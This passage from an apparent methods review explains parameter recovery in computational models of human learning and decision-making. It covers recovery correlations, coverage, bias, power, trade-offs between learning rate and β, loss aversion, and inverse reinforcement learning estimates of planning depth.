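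RMSE is in the same units as the parameter, so comparing it across parameters can mislead. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) criticizes an article that called one parameter less stable than another because their RMSEs were 0.962 and 0.050. The first parameter had generating values of 5 and 10, while the second could only lie between 0 and 1. A common fix is to divide RMSE by the range of the generating values, as *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) does for a model of travel choices. This removes the units, but the same errors then look smaller whenever the researcher simulates a wider range.

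When a method returns an interval as well as an estimate, *coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the generating value. For 95% intervals, it should be 95%. Very wide intervals can have good coverage and still be of little use, so *Graph-Guided Bayesian Factor Analysis* (2026) defines average width alongside coverage. In *SEAM* (2023), which models eye movements in reading, the 95% intervals almost always contain the generating values but are fairly wide. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, point out that a method that ignores the data and returns the prior can have perfect coverage when the generating values come from that prior.

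Average coverage can also hide poor coverage for unusual people. Suppose true values have a variance of 1 across a group, and each person's data give an estimate with an error variance of 1. A Bayesian method that uses the group's distribution as its prior gives 95% intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time overall. Coverage is 99% for a person at the group mean but 78% for a person two standard deviations above it. Rank-based checks, which test the whole posterior, also average over the prior, so they can miss the same problem.

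These measures cover one parameter at a time, so they miss trade-offs like the one between β and the value difference. Wilson and Collins recommend checking the correlations among recovered parameters to find such trade-offs. Suppose learning rate and β, in standardized units, are uncorrelated across simulated people and each has a variance of 1. If their estimation errors also have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.8, the recovered values will have a correlation of −0.4. A psychologist who found −0.4 in real participants might conclude that fast learners choose more erratically, even though the fitting procedure alone would produce that correlation.

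### Why a wider range gives a higher correlation

Let V be the variance of the generating values and σ² the variance of the estimation errors, and suppose the errors are unrelated to the generating values. The recovered values then have variance V + σ², and their covariance with the generating values is V. Dividing the squared covariance by the product of the two variances gives

r² = V / (V + σ²)

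With σ² = 1, the correlation is 0.45 if V is 0.25, 0.71 if V is 1, and 0.95 if V is 9, even though the errors are the same size in all three cases. A constant bias doesn't affect the correlation, because adding the same number to every estimate changes neither their variance nor their covariance with anything else.

A recovery correlation depends on both the measurement procedure and the people it is applied to. If real people vary less than the simulated ones, their estimates will distinguish them less well than the correlation indicates. This is a serious problem when the simulation uses parameter values fitted to real behavior, because fitted values do not have the same variance as true values.

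### The distortion from simulating at fitted values

Suppose V = σ² = 1 for the real participants. The correlation between their true and estimated values is then √(1/2) = 0.71. The researcher can't see the true values, so they simulate from the estimates, which contain both real differences and error and so have a variance of V + σ² = 2. Refitting adds new errors with a variance of 1, and the recovery correlation becomes

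√(2 / (2 + 1)) = 0.82

The researcher has treated the noise of the first fit as real variation between people. If r is the correlation from a check that simulates data from fitted estimates, the squared correlation between true and estimated values is 2 − 1/r². A recovery correlation of 0.90 therefore implies a correlation of 0.87 between true and estimated values, but 0.75 implies only 0.47. The formula gives zero when r is √(1/2), or about 0.71. A check would produce this value even if all participants were identical, because their estimates would still scatter with variance σ².

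Wu and colleagues fitted each participant separately by maximum likelihood and simulated from the estimates, so this distortion could affect their check. Hierarchical estimates distort in the other direction. With V = σ² = 1, the best guess for each person is halfway between their own estimate and the group mean. Halving the distances from the mean reduces the variance from 2 to 0.5, which is less than the true variance of 1. Simulating from these shrunken values gives a correlation of √(0.5/1.5) = 0.58. Refitting with a hierarchical method leaves this correlation unchanged because it pulls everyone toward the mean by the same fraction.

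Drawing parameters uniformly between the lowest and highest fitted values also distorts the results, because it makes extreme values as common as average ones. In a normally distributed sample of 100 people, the lowest and highest values are typically about five standard deviations apart, and a uniform distribution over that range has about twice the variance of the sample. The range also widens as the sample grows. With 1,000 people, the value in the last row of this table would rise to about 0.94, even though no one's estimate would be more accurate.

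| Generating values | Variance | Recovery correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the true group distribution | 1 | 0.71 |
| Shrunken fitted values | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Unshrunken fitted values | 2 | 0.82 |
| Uniform between the lowest and highest unshrunken fits of 100 people | about 4.2 | about 0.90 |

These figures assume that errors are unbiased and equally large for everyone. Real models depart from these assumptions, particularly for β, whose errors grow with its value, but the direction of each distortion is still a useful guide.

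One remedy is to draw the generating values from the estimated group distribution, as *A learning mechanism* did. If the hierarchical model has estimated the group's variance correctly, the generating values have variance V and the correlation is 0.71. Drawing a random value from each participant's posterior, as in *A systematic investigation*, works equally well under the right group-level prior, because the uncertainty in the posteriors restores the variance that shrinkage removed. With a nearly flat prior, it makes the problem worse, because the draws contain the estimation error twice and their variance is V + 2σ² = 3.

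Researchers who have only separate maximum-likelihood fits can measure σ² by simulation and subtract it from the variance of the estimates. In the example, this gives 2 − 1 = 1, the correct V.

### Cutoffs

Papers set different thresholds for recovery, so a correlation of 0.8 can count as acceptable, good or excellent. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* rates a correlation above 0.75 as good and one above 0.90 as excellent. The scale described earlier from *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* rates anything above 0.75 as excellent. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* considers recovery acceptable above 0.70.

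Other studies set no explicit threshold. Pauli and colleagues switched to a simpler model when one parameter's correlation was only 0.11. Seon and Chung described all five of their parameters as recoverable, the weakest with r = 0.43 and a p-value of 0.0038. The p-value shows only that the correlation is probably not zero. With 5,000 simulated agents, even r = 0.05 would be significant. However, Seon and Chung simulated from hierarchical estimates, so 0.43 may well understate how recoverable the parameter is.

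At r = 0.8, the standard deviation of the errors is three quarters of the standard deviation of people's true values. If true values and errors are normally distributed, the estimates put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 80% of the time, which is a weak basis for deciding how to treat an individual patient. Even r = 0.5 may be enough to compare the averages of two large groups, because errors average out. At that correlation, the estimates have four times the variance of the true values, so the researcher needs about four times as many people as with perfect measurement.

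Even a very high correlation (r) between true and recovered parameters is not enough to support conclusions about absolute size. An economist predicting how consumers will respond to a tax needs estimates with little bias, which r does not measure. Any cutoff for r is also easy to pass by simulating a wider range of parameter values. It makes more sense to work out how large an error would undermine the intended conclusion, then compare that with the bias and RMSE in the range where real people fall.

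### Estimating statistical power

Many researchers are less interested in individual parameter values than in whether two groups differ, or whether a parameter is related to something else, such as symptoms of depression. They can simulate the whole study by choosing a difference between the groups, simulating participants for each, fitting the model, running the planned statistical test, and repeating this many times. *Power* is the share of simulations in which the test detects the difference. Wilson and Collins recommend this procedure, although their article accidentally defines power as how often the tests detect no effect.

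For example, suppose the true averages of two groups of 64 people are half a standard deviation apart. A researcher who could observe the true values would detect this difference 80% of the time with a standard t-test at the 5% level. With V = σ² = 1, estimation error reduces the power to about 51%, and the researcher would need 128 people per group to bring it back to 80%.

Simulating from unshrunken fitted values makes the correlation look too good, but it can make the estimated power too low. If the researcher adds the same difference between the groups to these values, the simulated people vary too much within each group, and the estimated power falls to about 37%.

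Estimation error also weakens a parameter's observed correlations with other variables. If a parameter's true correlation with symptoms is 0.30 and its estimates correlate 0.71 with the true values, the expected correlation between estimates and symptoms is 0.30 × 0.71 = 0.21. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power takes about 85 people, while detecting 0.21 takes about 172. A researcher who relied on the inflated recovery correlation of 0.82 would recruit about 129 people and have only 68% power.

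*Depressive symptoms are associated with blunted reward learning in social contexts* reports 100 such simulations for each parameter, with 100 people in each. The researchers made one parameter correlate with an invented depression score and set the others at random. After refitting, the correlation was significant in every simulated dataset for the parameters they cared most about. But the correlations averaged 0.73, which is practically always significant in a sample of 100. A correlation of 0.2 would be significant only about half the time.

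Their simulations also tested whether an effect on one parameter could be mistaken for an effect on another. This happened in less than 10% of cases, except for the learning rate and choice temperature in a condition without social information. When β and the learning rate trade off, a difference in one can easily be mistaken for a difference in the other, so a power analysis should count how often the test finds an effect on the wrong parameter as well as how often it detects the true effect.

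## What recovery studies have found in models of learning and choice

When researchers fit the same model that generated the data, any error in the estimates comes from the data or the estimator. Even then, they recover some parameters of widely used models almost exactly and others hardly at all.

### Bias in the 20-choice example

In the 20-choice example, the estimates of β are too high on average. If a person makes n choices and picks the better option with probability p each time, the bias is approximately

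bias ≈ (2p − 1) / (2np(1 − p))

which is 0.6/6.4 = 0.09 for 20 choices and a true β of 1.39, where p = 0.8. The standard error, the typical scatter of the estimates, is about 1/√(np(1 − p)) = 0.56, six times as large. For one person, then, the bias hardly matters. In an average over 100 such people, the standard error falls to 0.056 but the bias is still 0.09.

The formula doesn't account for the 1.2% of simulated datasets that have no finite estimate. Without them, the exact average of the estimates is 1.47, so the formula works well at this β. It fails for people who choose more consistently. With a true β of 3, the person never chooses the worse option in 38% of datasets, which makes the estimate infinite. The formula predicts an upward bias of 0.50, but the highest finite estimate is ln(19/1) = 2.94, from 19 better choices and one worse choice. A researcher who drops the infinite estimates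 will therefore underestimate this β every time.

### Subtracting a simulated bias

A recovery check measures bias, so a researcher can subtract it from the estimate. For the person with 16 better choices and 4 worse ones, the researcher simulates many datasets at β = 1.39, finds that the finite estimates are 0.09 too high on average, and reports 1.39 − 0.09 = 1.30. Adding half a choice to each count gives almost the same result without simulation, since ln(16.5/4.5) = 1.30. This method also gives a finite estimate when there are no worse choices. Its average over all possible datasets is within 0.003 of the true β.

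The simulated bias has a standard error of 0.56/√R, where R is the number of simulated datasets. Subtracting the simulated bias makes the estimate more accurate only if this standard error is smaller than the bias of 0.09, which takes roughly 40 datasets.

Infinite estimates can also make the correction far too large. With an upper limit of 100, subtracting the mean error of 1.22 reduces an estimate of 1.39 to 0.17, so someone who took the better option 80% of the time would appear to choose almost at random.

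Keeping some bias can make estimates more accurate. When true values and estimation errors both have a variance of 1, halving each estimate's distance from a known group mean introduces bias but reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0.5. If the researcher simulates from these estimates and subtracts the bias, the average squared error rises to 0.625. Repeating the correction until no bias remains returns the error to 1.

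### Learning rate and β

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* simulates 1,000 players who each play two slot machines 1,000 times. Their learning rates (α) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their β values come from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The estimates of β are best when the true value is between 1 and 10, but nearly half of the players fall outside that range. For those players, the estimates of α are also worse, with more errors above 0.25. When β is very low, choices are so random that they show little effect of learning. When β is very high, players nearly always choose the machine they estimate to be better, so their choices reveal little about how much better they estimate it to be.

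The two parameters also trade off, because both affect how quickly a player improves and how well they end up playing. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, write a common learning model in a form that makes the reason clear:

x(t) = (1 − α) × x(t − 1) + α × β × u(t)

Here x is a machine's learned value multiplied by β, and u is 1 if the player has just chosen the machine and won, and 0 otherwise. A win adds α × β to x, and this increase shrinks to α × β × (1 − α)ᵏ after k more plays. The immediate effect of a win depends only on the product of α and β, so to separate them, the researcher has to see how quickly the effect fades.

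The table shows how likely a player is to choose a machine that has paid out once, if neither machine has paid out before or since.

| Plays since the win | α = 0.2, β = 5 | α = 0.25, β = 4 | α = 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 69% | 68% | 62% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 63% | 60% | 53% |

The first two players never differ by much more than two percentage points, so telling them apart would take a great many choices. If the errors in α and β have a correlation of −0.8, the standard error of each is 1.67 times what it would be if the researcher knew the other parameter's value.

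One solution is to fix the learning rate. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* uses a task with deterministic feedback, in which the two parameters were too strongly correlated to estimate separately. The researchers set the learning rate to 0.06 for everyone, and recovery correlations for the remaining parameters were above 0.99. But the simulation and the refit both assumed this learning rate, so the high correlations are not evidence that 0.06 was right. The researchers therefore also repeated their model comparison with six learning rates between 0.01 and 0.20.

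### When high learning rates disappear

The bandit study in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* replaces the softmax rule with a simpler kind of noise. The player decides on the machine that currently looks better, but a slip reverses the decision with a fixed probability. The researchers simulated 60 players for each of 81 combinations of learning rate and slip probability, with 300 choices per player. They recovered slip probabilities with negligible bias. They also recovered learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 well when the slip probability was below 0.4, but did not recover learning rates above 0.5 well.

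More data would not help with these high learning rates. In this task, one machine's chance of paying out is always one minus the other's, so the player needs to estimate only the chance that the right-hand machine pays. An outcome that favors the right-hand machine moves this estimate a fraction α of the way toward 1, leaving it at α or higher, and an outcome that favors the left moves it the same fraction toward 0, leaving it at 1 − α or lower. If α is above 0.5, the latest outcome alone therefore determines which machine looks better.

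Players with learning rates of 0.6 and 0.9 would make identical decisions after the same outcomes, so the likelihood is flat across that range. Slips affect the average estimate, but removing them would not make the true value recoverable. When the learning rate is below 0.5, a run of earlier outcomes can outweigh the latest one, and the length of the run needed depends on the learning rate. A softmax rule would preserve some information about high learning rates too, because choice probabilities would then depend on the size of the value difference.

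The same limit applies to real players. This learning model best described 16 of the 60 participants, with estimated learning rates from 0.10 to 0.67. An estimate of 0.67 means only that the player's learning rate is probably above 0.5.

### Effort for oneself and for others

Lockwood, Wittmann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort*, studied how much people dislike working for someone else's benefit. On each of 200 trials, participants chose between resting for 1 credit and squeezing a grip sensor for 2 to 10 credits. Half the time the credits went to another person. In the model that best described most participants, the value of working is

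value = reward − K × effort²

with one K for oneself, another for the other person, and a single β.

The recovery study simulated 25,856 participants by combining 16 values of each K with 101 values of β and adding a little noise to each value. It then fitted the model to each simulated participant's data from ten random starting points. The correlations between true and recovered values were 0.98 for each K and 0.80 for β.

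K recovers well because it determines which offers are worth taking, and the offers covered every combination of five rewards and five effort levels. β determines only how sharply people switch from accepting to refusing, and half of its simulated values were above 5, where further increases change few choices. The grid ran up to K = 1.5, while the participants' median estimates were 0.07 for themselves and 0.15 for the other person. K's 0.98 therefore partly reflects an unusually wide range.

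Lockwood and colleagues also tried models with a free weight on the reward, but model recovery for these was generally poor. A likely reason is another trade-off with β. If w is the weight on the reward, the log odds of choosing to work are

β × w × reward − β × K × effort² − β

Only the last term, which comes from the fixed value of resting, separates w from β.

### Adding parameters to a model of generosity

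*Inferring Hidden Motives* shows how recovery can change as a model gains parameters. In its task, a person chooses between two ways of dividing points between themselves and someone else. The researchers compared 526 possible reward models and picked the best-fitting one for each number of parameters from one to nine. They then simulated 73 people making 60 choices each, with parameters drawn evenly from the whole permitted range, and refitted the model.

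| Parameters | Mean recovery correlation | Altruism | Worst parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

Recovery declines unevenly as parameters are added because it also depends on which parameters the model contains. For example, recovery is better with seven parameters than with six, and the altruism parameter recovers about as well with seven parameters as with two.

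The seven-parameter model fitted the real participants best after a penalty for complexity. Its weights on one's own payoff and the other person's recovered well, at 0.83 and 0.86. Envy (the dislike of being behind) recovered at 0.71 and guilt (the dislike of being ahead) at 0.60. Three exponents, which describe how value grows with the size of a payoff or a gap, recovered at 0.67, 0.39 and 0.37. All payoffs were between 1 and 5 points, a range so narrow that curvature is hard to detect. For example, a weight of 1 with an exponent of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5 with an exponent of 1 both make a 4-point advantage worth 2, so only smaller advantages can distinguish them. The complexity penalty depends on the number of parameters but not on how well they can be estimated, so the model that fits best after the penalty can still contain parameters that are of little use for describing individuals.

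To check whether the group averages were biased, the researchers simulated new choices from the participants' fitted values, refitted the model, and compared the new averages with the old. The exponent for the other person's payoff had almost no bias, so its average may be trustworthy even though individual estimates are poor. The exponent for one's own payoff was too high by 0.31 standard deviations across participants, and the exponent for inequality was too low by 0.37. With 73 people, the standard error of the average is 0.12 standard deviations, so both biases are about three standard errors. The researchers did not subtract the biases from the fitted averages of 0.83 and 1.38, but they concluded that the true averages are further from 1, which means that value is more curved than the estimates imply.

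### Loss aversion from accept–reject choices

Walasek and Stewart (2021) argue that researchers cannot accurately estimate an individual's loss aversion from decisions to accept or reject gambles. The softmax model itself suggests one reason. For a coin toss that pays G or costs L, the log odds of accepting are

β × (G − λ × L) = β × G − β × λ × L

The choices determine how strongly acceptance depends on gains (β) and on losses (β × λ). The estimate of λ is the second number divided by the first, so when the estimated β is close to zero, a tiny change in it can change the estimated λ enormously.

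For example, a person with λ = 2 and β = 0.1 gets 20 offers of each of two coin tosses. Both pay $20 on heads, but on tails the first costs $10 and the second $20. The person has a 50% chance of accepting each offer of the first toss and a 12% chance for the second, so the expected numbers of acceptances are 10 and 2.4. Here are some results that could easily occur by chance.

| Accepts when the loss is $10 | Accepts when the loss is $20 | Estimated β | Estimated λ |
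|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.07 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.03 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.007 | 10.4 |

The last two rows differ by a single refusal, which triples the person's apparent loss aversion. The two estimates also move in opposite directions, so a person who happens to choose erratically tends to look more loss-averse.

A general reluctance to gamble can also be hard to distinguish from loss aversion. If a model includes this reluctance as a constant in the log odds, and all the losses on offer are about the same size, a more negative constant has nearly the same effect as a larger λ.

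Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, found strong correlations between the parameters of the value function and those of the choice rule in models of risky choice, categorization and memory. Their simulations show that these correlations make it harder to detect differences between groups and associations with other variables. For example, the curvature of the value function can trade off against β. If the value of money is its square root, $100 and $64 are worth 10 and 8, a difference of 2. If value equals the amount, the difference is 36, so β must be 18 times smaller to predict the same choice probabilities.

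### Remedies

Choosing better options can help more than adding trials. In the loss-aversion example, 20 offers of the $20/$10 toss give λ a standard error of about 0.45 at best. If β per dollar stays the same, offering the same person a toss that wins $40 or loses $20 halves that to about 0.22. Reaching 0.22 with the smaller toss would take 80 offers. Both tosses are informative because someone with λ = 2 is indifferent between accepting and rejecting them. The researcher doesn't know λ in advance, so the experiment needs a range of gain-to-loss ratios, or a program that picks each offer based on earlier answers.

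Some common designs have none of the necessary variation. *Inferring Hidden Motives* gives the example of dividing a fixed sum between two people. Until the shares are equal, giving the other person more always reduces the gap, so generosity and a dislike of inequality lead to the same choices. Varying all four payoffs independently separates the two motives. When the payoffs are random, however, 4% of the games offer the same division twice, so choices in those games provide no information about either motive.

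Response times can add information that choices lack. *Drift diffusion* models treat a decision as an accumulation of evidence toward one of two boundaries, and the evidence accumulates faster when the options differ more in value. If someone always picks the better option, their choices no longer show how large the difference is, but their response times still may. *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion Models* describes software that fits learning, choices and response times together.

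Extra data must depend on the parameter of interest to make its estimate more precise. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that response times make estimates more reliable. They modeled how older adults talked their way through an imaginary shopping trip. One parameter, which works like β, describes the choice of route, and four others describe speech length, duration, pauses and turns in the dialog. In simulations, each estimate responded to its own parameter, with standardized slopes of 0.70 to 0.97, and hardly at all to the others. But the β-like parameter affects only the choice of route in this model, so the speech data cannot make its estimate more precise.

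A different error term can weaken the trade-off with β. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues report improvements from two alternatives. One is a constant error rate, so that people pick the option they prefer with the same probability however small the difference. The other lets the person's parameters vary randomly, so that loss aversion, for instance, changes from one choice to the next. With a constant error rate, rescaling all the values doesn't change the choice probabilities, so there is no scale for β to offset. But a constant error rate also ignores the size of value differences, and the bandit study with slips shows that this makes high learning rates impossible to tell apart.

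Hierarchical priors help when each person provides little data. Suppose β has a normal distribution across the group, with a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Taking the peak of each person's posterior then gives these estimates for the 20-choice task:

| Better choices out of 20 | Maximum likelihood | With the group prior |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 1.68 |
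| 20 | infinite | 1.99 |

The prior removes the infinite estimate and reduces scatter, but it also makes the estimate too low for a person who really is unusually consistent. It cannot separate parameters that trade off exactly.

Adding a parameter can improve recovery. Wilson and Collins simulated players who favored one side of the screen, with 10 games of 50 choices each. Including this side bias in the fitted model greatly improved the estimates of both α and β. A model without the bias treats the choices it causes as random noise.

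### Recovering values without the parameters

Many researchers need the learned values more than the parameters, for instance to look for brain activity that rises and falls with them. In the table of players above, α = 0.2 with β = 5 and α = 0.25 with β = 4 give almost the same values after a single win. A recovery study can test directly how well the values are recovered by comparing the generating and recovered values, or the choice probabilities they imply, on every trial.

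Zhu and colleagues tested how well several fitting methods recover parameters and choice probabilities, using 1,000 simulated players per task and 200 choices each. In the two-machine tasks, Bayesian sampling was slightly better than the other methods at recovering both. The hardest task had ten machines and 40 parameters, including separate learning rates for each machine and a tendency to repeat choices. On that task, the methods recovered choice probabilities about equally well, but some made larger errors in the parameters. Zhu and colleagues infer that several sets of parameters could produce the same behavior. They consider the errors unimportant in practice because the average per parameter is below 1, but an error below 1 can still be large for a learning rate, which must lie between 0 and 1.

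Their own method estimates the values first and finds α and β afterward, if at all. It lets the influence of past wins fade in any decreasing pattern, instead of by the same fraction each time. This relaxed problem has no false peaks where a fitting program could get stuck. Its maximum log-likelihood is at least as high as that of the original model, so if an ordinary fit comes close to this maximum, the program has found nearly the best parameters for the data, and any remaining recovery error is due to the data.

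Values that recover well in one task may not do so in another. The players with α = 0.2, β = 5 and α = 0.5, β = 2 both have a 73% chance of choosing a machine that has just paid out for the first time. If that machine then pays out on every play, and the other never has, the chance rises toward 99% for the first player and 88% for the second. A researcher who wants to use the values in a task with frequent wins should therefore test recovery in that task.

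## Recovery tests in inverse reinforcement learning

Recovery studies of simple choice models can be very large. Lockwood and colleagues refitted their model to more than 25,000 simulated participants. In IRL, a single refit can take days because the value of an action depends on everything that may follow it. For each new reward it tries, the fitting program must compute how a person with that reward would plan before it can compare predicted actions with observed ones.

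*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models behavior in two video games. In the first, 52 people tried to cross a series of roads within 30 seconds. They scored points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the color of the car. In the second, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway with 35 other cars until they crashed, ran out of fuel or had overtaken everyone, and they earned more points the faster they went. Both games offer five actions at each step, but describing one moment takes 113 numbers in the crossing game and 11 in the highway game. Kim and colleagues use a neural network to compute a reward from the situation and the action, because few situations occur twice and a table with one reward per situation would be useless.

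Their method, adversarial IRL, trains this reward network together with a simulated player. The network learns to tell the participant's actions from the simulated player's and assigns higher rewards to actions that look like the participant's. The simulated player learns by trial and error to earn those rewards. For the crossing game, training runs for 20,000 rounds and takes up to 75 hours per participant. At that rate, training on 1,000 simulated participants one after another could take more than eight years.

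### Comparing two reward functions

A plot of recovered against generating parameters makes little sense for a neural network, because its weights have no individual meaning. The reward network in the highway game has 217 parameters. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the reward for any action. Each layer has eight units, so at least 40,320 different lists describe the same reward function.

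The researcher therefore has to compare the rewards themselves over many states and actions. A simple correlation can mislead, because shaping changes rewards without changing behavior. The rider and the trainspotter in the commuter example behave identically, yet their rewards have a correlation of −0.37. Subtracting the average reward in each state raises the correlation only to −0.32, because it makes the two rewards agree at the station but not at home, where shaping changed the reward for only one of the two actions.

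A safer method is to compute the softmax policy for each reward and compare the logarithms of the action probabilities. Both commuters' rewards then give the same log-policy reward, so the correlation becomes 1. This also removes differences in scale, as long as each policy uses its own β. The researcher must solve one more planning problem for each reward, and the result applies only to the environment used to compute the policies. Rewards that match there may still predict different behavior when the station is locked.

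Kim and colleagues compared the raw rewards from their method with those from standard adversarial IRL, which puts no limit on how far ahead people plan. Correlations over all five actions in every situation in a participant's training data averaged 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the highway game. Training the same method twice from different random starting points gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 in the crossing game, so part of the disagreement is noise from training. Shaping may explain some of the rest. The standard method learns a separate shaping term, which in one training run accounted for a median of 41% of the variance in reward and shaping combined.

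Agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either reward is correct, because both infer rewards from the same actions under similar assumptions. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the learned reward as a description of a person within one environment and do not claim it is the person's true reward.

The mathematics of the method gives another reason for caution. Kim and colleagues' own version has no separate shaping term. Its estimate of the probability that an action came from the participant is

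exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where π is the simulated player's policy. Once the simulated player imitates the participant perfectly, the best estimate is one half, which requires r(s, a) = log π(a | s). Perfect training would therefore end at the log-policy reward, and a recovery check that simulated from this reward would succeed whatever the participant valued. The rewards that Kim and colleagues obtained differ from this limit. They favor moving forward over waiting in all ten types of situation that the researchers compared, although participants waited more often in six of them.

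### Hand-written rewards and fitted people

A common IRL benchmark avoids the log-policy problem by starting from a reward that the researchers wrote themselves. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, did this for Pac-Man and the ghost that chases him, and for two drivers, one of whom has to merge. They tuned the rewards by hand until the behavior looked reasonable, simulated 30 interactions in each game, and found that the learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones. But each agent's reward has only three weights, so a random guess would put them in the right order one time in six.

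This benchmark does test the reward, because the true reward did not come from the estimator. But it covers only the rewards that the researchers thought of, and real people may want other things. When Tian and colleagues fitted their model to 30 recorded merges in real traffic, they had no true reward to compare with the estimates, so they measured how well the model reproduced 15 other merges. Its predictions of whether drivers would yield were 93% accurate, compared with 73% and 60% for two other methods. That accuracy is useful for predicting traffic, but it does not show that the estimated reward is correct, because a wrong reward can also predict behavior perfectly.

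Simulating from a model fitted to a person produces more realistic behavior, in situations that people actually encounter. For the reward, however, this reintroduces the problem of simulating from a fitted reward. The approach is better suited to other parts of the model, and Kim and colleagues used it for one of them.

### Recovering planning depth

Kim and colleagues wanted to measure how far ahead people look. Their model has four policies for each participant, all trained on the same reward. In the crossing game, the policies add up rewards over 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps, and each uses a learned estimate for everything after that. The highway policies add up rewards over 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Another network, the *router*, gives the probability of using each policy in each situation.

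The number of steps is only a rough stand-in for foresight. If the learned estimates of later rewards were perfect, all four policies would receive the same training signal on average, so the differences between them partly reflect errors in those estimates.

The researchers compute two measures from the router. The *depth shift* is a person's average planning depth in danger minus their average depth in safety. In the crossing game, danger means being on a road with a car right next to the player. *Depth variability* measures how much the choice of depth depends on the situation:

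variability = H(average mix of depths) − average of H(mix in each situation)

H is entropy, which is zero when one depth is certain and largest when all depths are equally likely. A person who always looks 2 steps ahead in half of all situations and always 10 in the other half has a variability of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A person who chooses between the two depths by coin toss in every situation has the same average mix but a variability of zero.

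To check recovery, Kim and colleagues built a synthetic agent from each participant's fitted model. The agent played the same maps as the participant, in the same order. At every step, it drew a depth from the participant's router and then an action from the policy for that depth. The researchers then fitted a new router to the agent's actions, with as much training as for a real participant, and compared the two routers in the situations the agent had encountered.

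In the crossing game, the recovered depth shifts put the participants in nearly the same order as the generating shifts, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The rank correlation for depth variability was only 0.59. In the highway game, the researchers repeated the check for three separately trained models and got 0.72 to 0.84 for the shift and 0.60 to 0.72 for variability. All these figures may be somewhat too high, because the generating routers are noisy estimates.

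### Agents that never adapt

Kim and colleagues also simulated agents that do not adjust their planning to the situation. Each agent used its participant's average mix of depths in every situation, so its true depth shift and depth variability were both zero. In the crossing game, the routers refitted to these agents still had a median variability of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the participants' own routers. More than half of the variability measured for a typical participant could therefore be an artifact of the fitting.

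The artifact arises because variability cannot be negative. Suppose an agent tosses a coin between two depths in every situation. With limited data, the refitted router might put the chances at 70/30 in half the situations and 30/70 in the others. The estimated variability is then 0.69 − 0.61 = 0.08. Reversing the errors also gives 0.08, so they cannot cancel out. Errors in the depth shift can go in either direction, and the shift was less affected. Its median size was 0.18 steps for the agents that never adapt and 0.73 for the participants' own routers.

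The amount of training also matters. As Kim and colleagues trained the routers for longer on the crossing data, average variability rose from 0.31 after 250 steps to 1.13 after 10,000 (the maximum for four depths is ln 4 = 1.39). The model's predictions for new maps got worse over the same range, which suggests that much of the added variability was noise.

These results change how to interpret one of the study's main findings. Participants who scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire had lower depth variability (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033). This may not mean that anxious people adapt their planning less to the situation, because the agents that never adapt produced a similar correlation, −0.24, between their recovered variability and the anxiety scores of the matching participants. The agents with the participants' own routers produced a correlation of −0.17, and with 52 people the difference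 between −0.24 and −0.17 could easily be chance.

Kim and colleagues conclude that differences in people's average mix of depths could produce such a correlation on their own. Under the formula, a person who uses one of two depths 95% of the time can't have a variability above 0.20, whether real or spurious, while an even mix allows up to 0.69. So perhaps anxious participants used a narrower mix of policies overall but adapted as much as anyone else.

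The depth shift passed a similar test. In the highway game, more impulsive people had a larger shift, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjustment for their game scores. Synthetic agents with the participants' own routers had a correlation of 0.28. Kim and colleagues then replaced each agent's situation-dependent mix with a fixed average, taken from its own participant, the whole group or another participant. The correlations fell to between −0.19 and 0.11.

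### What stayed fixed

In all of these checks, Kim and colleagues refitted only the router and kept the reward and the four policies fixed. The refit therefore started with the exact policies that had produced the actions, which no researcher has for a real person. The 0.90 is evidence that the router can be recovered when everything else is known, but the checks do not test whether the method recovers the reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that if a person chose more erratically near cars, the recovered depth shift could change even though the person's planning depth had not.

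Retraining the whole model on the same participants roughly shows how much the fixed parts matter. In the crossing game, depth shifts from separate training runs had an average rank correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.90 in the recovery check. In the highway game the average was 0.20, although recovery had been at least 0.72 in every run. The policies evidently differ between runs, and the router's output changes with them. Averaging over three runs, as Kim and colleagues do, reduces this noise but does not eliminate it.

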